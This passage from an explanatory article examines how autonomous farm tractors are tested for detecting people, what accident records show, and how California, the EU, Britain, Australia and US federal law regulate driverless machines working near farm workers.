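Counting encounters with people is much more informative. By the same arithmetic, 300 encounters without a miss show with 95% confidence that the machine misses fewer than 1% of people, and 3,000 show that it misses fewer than 0.1%. Testers could stage 3,000 encounters in 250 hours if each took five minutes, but the result would apply only to encounters like the staged ones.

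### Recording close calls

Shutske and ten colleagues made a related proposal in a 2025 paper, *SAFER AG – Risk Assessment, Data, Design Standards, and Regulation*, which came out of workshops on farm robot safety. Risk assessment normally relies on past injuries to estimate how likely an accident is, but new machines have no such history, which Shutske calls a chicken-and-egg problem. He regards operating hours as only a start and also wants to know what the machine encountered during them, how its safety functions performed, and in what conditions the close calls happened.

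The paper suggests pooling these records anonymously by task and type of sensor, for example all tillage tractors with lidar. Pooling would especially help small companies, which have too few machines to learn much from their own records. A maker with a poor record would have less reason to hide it, but buyers couldn't find out whose machines had the most close calls.

However, a machine's own log doesn't record people the software fails to detect, even if the tractor passes half a metre from the head of a man lying in the crop. Finding such cases requires an independent check, such as having people review a sample of the raw video or having workers carry location tags during a trial. Without one, a poor detector could appear safer than a good one because it would record fewer encounters.

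Somebody also has to read the records. Emily Bryson, a scientist at California's pesticide regulator, told the state's advisory committee on autonomous tractors that public agencies couldn't process that much data and that it might be out of date when it arrived, according to Agri-Pulse. At the same meeting, a John Deere manager suggested supplementing field data with simulations, which are easier to plan. Neither the amount of data nor the delay seems a good reason not to record close calls, since even a manufacturer that shares nothing could use them to improve its own machines.

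### What is known about actual harm

The Californian committee found almost no hard data on injuries from autonomous tractors, in the state or abroad. Agri-Pulse reports that this is largely because accident reporting systems don't distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary machines. The absence of recorded deaths is therefore weak evidence of safety. Shutske notes that the American system for classifying work injuries only recently began to cover farm robots and autonomous machines, so the data may improve.

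The same gap also prevents us from seeing any benefit. According to KAN, at least half of accidents on manually operated farm machines happen when people climb on or off. Driverless machines could prevent many of these accidents.

Searching accident reports for "driverless" can be misleading. On October 22, 2022, a tractor killed a 73-year-old man in Cherokee County, Kansas, and a local television station headlined its report *Driverless tractor kills SE Kan. Man*. The tractor was an Allis-Chalmers 190, and the report mentions no automation. KY FACE's *Farmer Dies When Caught Beneath Overturned Tractor* (1998), a Kentucky investigation of another death, describes a tractor of the same model that had no roll-over frame or seat belt. The Kansas tractor was almost certainly an old machine that moved with nobody in the seat.

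The death also appears in the Central States Center for Agricultural Safety and Health's *Kansas Agricultural Fatalities & Injuries 2012-2023*, which was compiled from news clippings. The entry describes a "driver-less tractor" hitting the man's pickup but doesn't give the model. A researcher who had only this list could easily count the death as one caused by an autonomous tractor. But tractors could move without a driver long before automation, for example when left in gear, as in a 2018 injury on the same list.

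A tractor that killed a worker in New Zealand wasn't autonomous either, but workers controlled it remotely so that nobody had to sit at the wheel. It was towing a trailer through a broccoli field at 0.3 km an hour. According to WorkSafe New Zealand's *Court Summary*, on March 30, 2013, a worker pressed the stop switch at the back of the trailer so that the team could collect broccoli they had left behind. Instead of stopping, the tractor sped up to 6.7 km an hour. The worker ran after it and tried to climb the steps to the controls, but the left rear wheel caught him and the tractor ran over him.

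RNZ's *$25,400 fine for remote-controlled tractor fatality* (2014) reports that it was the worker's second day on the job. The company, Sundale Farm, pleaded guilty to a safety offence. WorkSafe New Zealand gives the fine as $25,000 rather than $25,400.

This failure involved no learned software and was the kind that ISO 25119 is meant to prevent. A driver in the seat could probably have braked, but with the seat empty, the only way to reach the brake was to climb onto the moving tractor. The regulator recommended regular maintenance of the remote control, an emergency stop on the trailer, and a switch that allows remote operation only in low gear. The switch would have limited the tractor's speed even if the stop control failed, and a working emergency stop would have let the worker halt the tractor without running after it.

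## What the law allows near workers

In most places, manufacturers and employers judge whether a driverless machine is safe enough to work near people, and the government steps in if someone gets hurt. California has instead required a person at the controls since the 1970s, and growers, manufacturers and unions have argued since 2018 about whether to change that.

### A rule written for drivers

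In California, a seven-member Standards Board appointed by the governor writes the workplace safety rules, and a separate body, Cal/OSHA, enforces them. Section 3441(b) requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". According to Agri-Pulse, the rule was aimed at rollovers and at drivers who jumped off moving machines.

The full text, reproduced in a board engineer's evaluation (Kernazitskas (2022), in *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation*), has a few exceptions. The operator may work from another place on the machine if the controls are within reach. A machine that follows a furrow may run with the operator on the ground, but only if it travels at two miles an hour or less and the operator stays within 10 feet (3 metres) of the controls and can see the path and any employees nearby. At that speed, a person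 can walk beside the machine and stop it. The text does not cover a tractor whose operator is half a mile away with a tablet.

### Two petitions

In November 2018, the Association of Equipment Manufacturers (AEM) asked for the rule to allow an operator who was not on the machine, provided that people used the machine according to the manufacturer's instructions. The Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *Amended Petition Decision of the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board* (2019) records that Cal/OSHA visited two sites with relevant technology and found very little data on its safety. The board refused the petition in May 2019. AEM's wording was weak in any case, because the only safeguard it required was whatever each manufacturer chose to write in its manual.

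Monarch, the electric tractor maker, filed a more detailed petition in December 2021. Besides the emergency stop buttons described earlier, it proposed warning signs and two trial periods. The tractor would work for up to 500 hours or a year with an operator aboard, then another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, without one. The tractor could move on from each period only if there had been no close calls, incidents, injuries or accidents.

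A thousand hours without an incident is very little evidence. By the arithmetic in the previous section, it shows only that incidents happen less than about once in 330 hours. The condition would also have given the maker a reason not to record close calls, since a single one could delay the product.

Monarch also proposed that the tractor come to a full stop before anyone got within seven feet (2.1 metres) of it, whatever implement it was pulling. That distance may suit a compact vineyard tractor, but the exception would have covered every tractor in the state. Someone standing seven feet from the side of a tractor pulling a 12-metre cultivator would be in the cultivator's path.

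Cal/OSHA recommended refusing the petition because there were too few data to show that an autonomous tractor was as safe as a human operator. But Kernazitskas thought the rule might be ambiguous, since it doesn't specify whether somebody watching from a laptop or phone is "at the vehicular controls", and recommended an advisory committee. The California Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board sided with Cal/OSHA, finding the rule clear and new rulemaking premature. The vote in June 2022 was four to three, according to Precision Farming Dealer (2022).

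### Why Monarch's trial settled nothing

The board said it would wait for the results of a trial that was already running. In August 2021 Cal/OSHA had given two employers in Northern California a temporary experimental variance, which is permission to depart from a rule in order to test something. They could use Monarch's tractors without a driver for up to five years, under conditions that depended on how close a worker was:

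| Distance from the tractor | What the tractor did |
|---|---|
| 16 to 33 feet (5 to 10 m) | Sounded an alarm and showed a visual warning |
| 7 to 16 feet (2 to 5 m) | Slowed down |
| Under 7 feet (2 m) | Stopped |

With the half-second delay and stronger brakes from the earlier examples, a tractor that began braking only seven feet from somebody straight ahead would have to be travelling slower than about 2.4 metres a second to avoid hitting them. The trial therefore relied on the tractor slowing down in time.

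Monarch gave officials data showing that its driverless tractors detected workers thousands of times a month. Like any machine's own log, the data would leave out anyone the sensors missed, which made it less useful as a record of encounters. The trial also barred employees from working within seven feet of the tractor, so it couldn't test the close work that Monarch eventually wanted to allow.

The state could not rely even on the data the trial did record. Dave Harrison, a member of the Cal/OSHA Standards Board, said at a November 2024 meeting that the data had turned out to be inaccurate for "a multitude of reasons", according to the meeting transcript. He didn't give the reasons, so it is unclear whether the fault lay with the sensors, the record-keeping or the way people used the tractors.

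### The 2024 memo

In a memo of August 30, 2024, Cal/OSHA withdrew its opposition to autonomous farm vehicles. According to Agri-Pulse, the agency also said in the memo that driverless machines could already work where no workers were in the zone of danger. For work among people, Cal/OSHA proposed starting with machines that weigh less than 500 pounds (227 kg), have less than 20 horsepower and travel at no more than two miles an hour.

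Eric Berg of Cal/OSHA told the board that small machines were ideal for collecting data because they work close to people, for instance in the grape harvest, and are much less likely to kill or seriously injure anyone. He said another reason for the speed limit was that a robot that sets the pace of work could force people to work faster, leading to more heat illness and strain injuries.

The limits on weight and speed make a collision much less harmful, but the limit on power does less to protect people from the tools, because 20 horsepower is enough to drive a dangerous blade.

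Critics thought the limits would exclude nearly everything farmers wanted to use. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Flash Report* pointed out that an ordinary residential ride-on mower weighs 300 to 700 pounds and has 13 to 24 horsepower, which would make many of them too heavy or too powerful. The board's chair, Joe Alioto, worried that a committee confined to machines within the limits would produce little of value. Harrison was more comfortable with the limits because he did not want employees put at risk to collect data.

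Nola Kennedy, another board member, suggested starting with fields where nobody else works, such as those being sprayed or tilled. Berg agreed that spraying was a good candidate, since the driver is usually the only employee there. Kennedy's approach is safer than putting small robots among pickers, and it would show whether machines stay inside their boundaries and stop on command. But it would give almost no evidence of how well they detect people. The board decided to let the committee discuss machines of any size.

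### The committee and its four options

Board staff had suggested an advisory committee in 2019 and 2022. It first met on March 26, 2025, at the invitation of its chair (Neidhardt (2025), in *Autonomous Agricultural Tractors Advisory Committee Meeting*). Its 26 members (Agri-Pulse, *California weighs benefit of standards proxy data in autonomous agriculture*) came from manufacturers, farm groups, unions, worker organisations, universities and state agencies. Cal-OSHA Reporter's *Electronic Summary Version* (2025) reported little consensus after two meetings. A third meeting, in Salinas that August, included a field demonstration.

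In November 2025 staff presented four options:

| Option | What it would mean | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Small machines only | Light, low-powered, slow machines could work among people | Excludes full-size tractors |
| Supervised testing | A safety driver or nearby observer during tests, as with driverless cars | Could take many years |
| Approval in advance | Cal/OSHA reviews every machine before commercial use, and makers promptly report accidents and near misses | Cal/OSHA may lack the staff |
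| No new rule | The operator rule stays, with exemptions case by case | Keeps most driverless machines away from workers |

AEM's *California Advocacy* (2025) estimated that a process modelled on the one for driverless cars could take close to a decade. That is a lobby group's estimate, but a slow process would be a problem for small companies. Connie Bowen, who invests in farm technology, told the board that start-ups raise enough money to last about 18 months at a time and would go out of business waiting a year or more for a permit.

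Several advocates of the technology preferred no new rule. Karen Carte of Agtonomy, which makes driverless systems and had applied for its own experimental variance, thought the other three options would add delay without settling how machines could work near people.

AEM says that the board "declined to vote" on the recommendation and sent the committee back to find something faster. But the Cal/OSHA Standards Board's *November 2025 Agenda* (2025) lists the committee's update among the reports, and Agri-Pulse quotes Alioto as saying that the update was purely informational. The board therefore probably did not reject anything, because it had no proposal to vote on.

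### The case for each side

Growers and makers have their strongest argument in jobs such as spraying and mowing, where the driver is often the only person in danger. Requiring a driver on the machine exposes that person to chemicals and overturns when there is often nobody else nearby to protect. Kernazitskas similarly noted that removing the employee from a hazard is the most effective way to control it. The 2024 memo already allows much of this work to be done without a driver. Rice Farming describes one person in a pickup at the edge of a field watching up to eight GUSS sprayers.

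The memo is much less useful for jobs that need people nearby. Bryan Little of the California Farm Bureau calls the result absurd, because similar driverless machines already work in California's parks and on its roadsides, where the farm rule doesn't apply. He wants the state to allow machines that meet international safety standards.

Growers also complain that the state will not change the rule without evidence that the rule itself prevents them from collecting. Michael Miiller, who represented winegrape growers on the committee, told The Mendocino Voice (2026) that unions wanted data from Californian farms, "and that data cannot be collected under existing law". He has proposed an interim period in which autonomous machines could operate while the state gathers its own data.

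Miiller is right that nobody can lawfully build up a long record of driverless work among Californian employees without a variance. But a maker can mount the cameras and software on a tractor with a driver aboard, and record whether the system would have stopped for each worker the driver saw. This would break no rule and would produce the figures on missed people that Monarch's trial lacked. The test could not show how workers behave around a driverless tractor, such as whether they walk closer because they trust it to stop.

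Data could also come from outside California. John Shutske, the Wisconsin safety specialist, told the committee that people's trust in the data matters more than where they were collected, and cited Carnegie Mellon research on automated tractors in a Florida orange grove. Tests in a Florida orchard can show how well a camera works, but they are less useful for judging safety around a Californian harvest crew that works within arm's reach of the machine.

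Worker advocates can reply that the grower saves a driver's wages, while the pickers on foot face a new danger that they did not choose and may be afraid to complain about. If the state allows the machines first and collects data afterwards, it will be testing them on those pickers. Rob Carrion, who represents a union of equipment operators, wants more information on incidents and near misses before the board decides. His request is reasonable after a trial with inaccurate data, especially as accident reports rarely identify autonomous machines.

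Shutske and other safety experts proposed measures that answer some of the concerns on both sides: design standards, automatic recording of near misses, clear boundaries, rules for notifying workers, and a final performance test for models that will work near people. The test matters most for workers, because a machine could meet all the other requirements and still fail to detect someone kneeling between the vines.

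### The position since Monarch's layoffs

On November 19, 2025, the day before the board heard the four options, Monarch gave notice that it was laying off 97 workers. The Mendocino Voice notes that the state had been waiting for evidence from this one company's trial. Miiller thinks the layoffs changed nothing because the process had already stalled. The variance was due to expire by August 2026 unless Cal/OSHA extended it.

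By the end of August 2026, the Cal/OSHA Standards Board had not put autonomous machines on any agenda that year or begun formal rulemaking on them. Its *September 2026 Agenda* (2026) has no item on them either. The agenda lists new rules on oil refineries and first aid for consideration, and 69 variances, all for elevators.

Growers have begun to use driverless machines at night. In April, Bonterra, an organic wine company, announced a pilot with six robots that treat 200 acres of vines near Hopland with ultraviolet light. Each robot weighs about 900 pounds, a tenth as much as a tractor and sprayer but nearly twice the weight limit Cal/OSHA has proposed for machines working near people.

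Angela Godwin, the county's agricultural commissioner, believes that this is lawful because a field with no employees in it is not a "place of employment". That fits Agri-Pulse's account of the 2024 memo, but The Mendocino Voice reports that Cal/OSHA has not confirmed her reading. Godwin also says that somebody in the field controls the equipment today, and her reasoning may not apply if that person is an employee.

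A field that counts as empty in this legal sense can still contain a child, because workplace rules of this kind protect employees and most of the children injured on American farms are not working. A grower who sends the crew home before starting a robot may have satisfied Cal/OSHA but still needs to know whether any children, including a neighbour's, are in the field.

### What the European Union requires

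The European Union regulates the machine's design. Its Machinery Regulation, 2023/1230, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from January 20, 2027. It doesn't forbid driverless machines near workers, but a maker may sell one only if the machine meets the regulation's safety requirements.

An autonomous mobile machine must either work in a zone enclosed by guards or protective devices, or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. A farmer can fence a yard but seldom a 40-hectare field, so most field machines will depend on detection. The regulation sets no detection rate or stopping distance, but the maker must show through a risk assessment that the machine is safe for its intended use and any reasonably foreseeable misuse.

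The machine's control system must carry out the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. A maker therefore can't justify a weak sensor by arguing that somebody will check the images. The rule is sensible because people often miss rare targets.

The supervisory function is the remote link through which the supervisor receives warnings and gives a few commands. It must provide a full and accurate view of the machine's operation and position. The machine must not work unless the function is active, so a machine that loses the link would have to stop. But the regulation doesn't require the supervisor to watch all the time, so it would not by itself prevent a farmer from sleeping while the machine works.

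A supervisor may only command the machine to start, stop, or move to a safe position. Read strictly, this does not obviously allow the supervisor to send the machine on a new route around an obstacle, as Deere's customers do by phone. A maker could argue that the machine chooses the new route itself and the supervisor only restarts it.

### Learned safety components

Makers can certify many kinds of machine themselves. According to Precision Farming Dealer, some critics of the Californian rule wrote in 2022 that the EU was considering self-certification for autonomous farm vehicles because the technology had proved reliable. The regulation that the EU adopted is stricter about software that learns. An independent body must assess any safety component with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, even if the maker has followed every relevant standard. The same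 applies to a learned safety system built into a machine.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term clearly covers a network that keeps learning during use. It is less clear whether it covers a network that the maker trained and then froze, which is how makers would normally supply software for detecting people. A narrow reading would exempt most such software from outside assessment, although a frozen network can misclassify a crouching man as a rock just as easily as one that is still learning.

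Machines with self-evolving behaviour must also record data about their safety decisions, and the maker must ensure the records are kept for a year. National authorities can request these records to check whether the machine meets the rules. This is weaker than the Californian option of prompt reporting, because an authority has to know to ask for the records.

### Why a driverless tractor is different

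The Machinery Regulation covers harvesters and most field robots. It excludes tractors that fall under the EU's separate law on farm vehicles, Regulation 167/2013, but covers machinery mounted on them. Under the tractor law, a national authority approves each type of tractor before the maker sells it. The law's detailed requirements cover matters such as brakes, roll-over protection and the driver's seat, and are written for tractors with a driver.

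A maker whose new technology doesn't fit those requirements can apply for an exemption by showing that it is at least as safe. The EU therefore has detailed rules for an autonomous weeding robot but far fewer for a driverless tractor, which may weigh thirty times as much. Both laws can apply when a tractor pulls an autonomous implement, even though the two move as a single unit near workers.

### Britain and Australia

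Britain and Australia each have an advisory code of practice for autonomous farm machinery. The British code, BS 8646:2023, is published by the national standards body and gives recommendations for using autonomous mobile machinery in agriculture and horticulture. It is for people who use the machines, whereas ISO 18497 is for designers. Ignoring the British code is not in itself illegal, but after an accident a court could treat the code as evidence of what a careful farmer would have done.

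Britain's binding rules are older and more general. Employers must protect employees, and other people affected by their work, including visiting children, as far as is reasonably practicable. The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998 also require remote-controlled, self-propelled machines to stop automatically when they leave their control range, and to have safeguards if they could crush or hit somebody. Britain has no separate operator rule like California's, so a British farmer may run a driverless tractor near workers if the risk assessment supports it.

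Grain Producers Australia and two other industry bodies launched the Australian code for field machinery with autonomous functions in 2021. Australian governments also approve codes of practice under their work safety laws, and courts can use those codes to judge whether an employer did enough. The farm machinery code does not have that status. Australian farmers' binding obligation is a general duty, much like the British one, to protect workers and other people as far as is reasonably practicable.

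These general duties are flexible, so a farmer can start using a new machine without waiting for a rule to change. But they also require a small farm to judge whether a complicated sensor is good enough, often using only the manufacturer's brochure.

### Federal law and the status of ISO standards

American federal law does not require farm machines to have a human operator. Kernazitskas found in 2022 that federal farm regulations require guards on moving parts and safety training, but don't specifically address driverless machines. Employers also have a general duty to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. For decades, though, Congress has barred the federal safety agency from spending money on enforcement at most farms with ten or fewer employees. On many American farms, a lawsuit after an injury is therefore a more realistic threat than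 an inspection.

ISO 18497 and ISO 25119 are voluntary. ISO is a federation of national standards bodies and can't make law, so its standards have legal force only when a government or a contract gives it to them. In the EU, if the European Commission lists the European edition of a standard in its Official Journal, the law presumes that a machine built to it meets the requirements the standard covers. A maker may use another method but must show that it works.

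| Place | What binds the maker or farmer | What is advice |
|---|---|---|
| California | An operator at the controls if employees are in the danger zone | ISO standards |
| Rest of the United States | Federal or state duties on guards, training and recognised hazards | ISO standards |
| European Union | The Machinery Regulation from January 2027, or the tractor law; national rules for employers | ISO standards, with a legal advantage if listed |
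| Britain | General safety duties and the 1998 equipment regulations | BS 8646:2023 and ISO standards |
| Australia | General safety duties | The 2021 industry code and ISO standards |

Little's proposal to admit machines that meet international standards would make ISO's advice binding in California. But Kernazitskas noted that the 2018 edition of the standard set out general principles without specific benchmarks. The 2024 edition still lets makers choose their own test methods. A state that adopted the standard unchanged could require tractors to detect people without limiting how many they may miss. To give nearby workers a definite level of protection, the board would have to add its own figures, such as a minimum detection rate for kneeling people and a maximum stopping distance with the heaviest implement attached.
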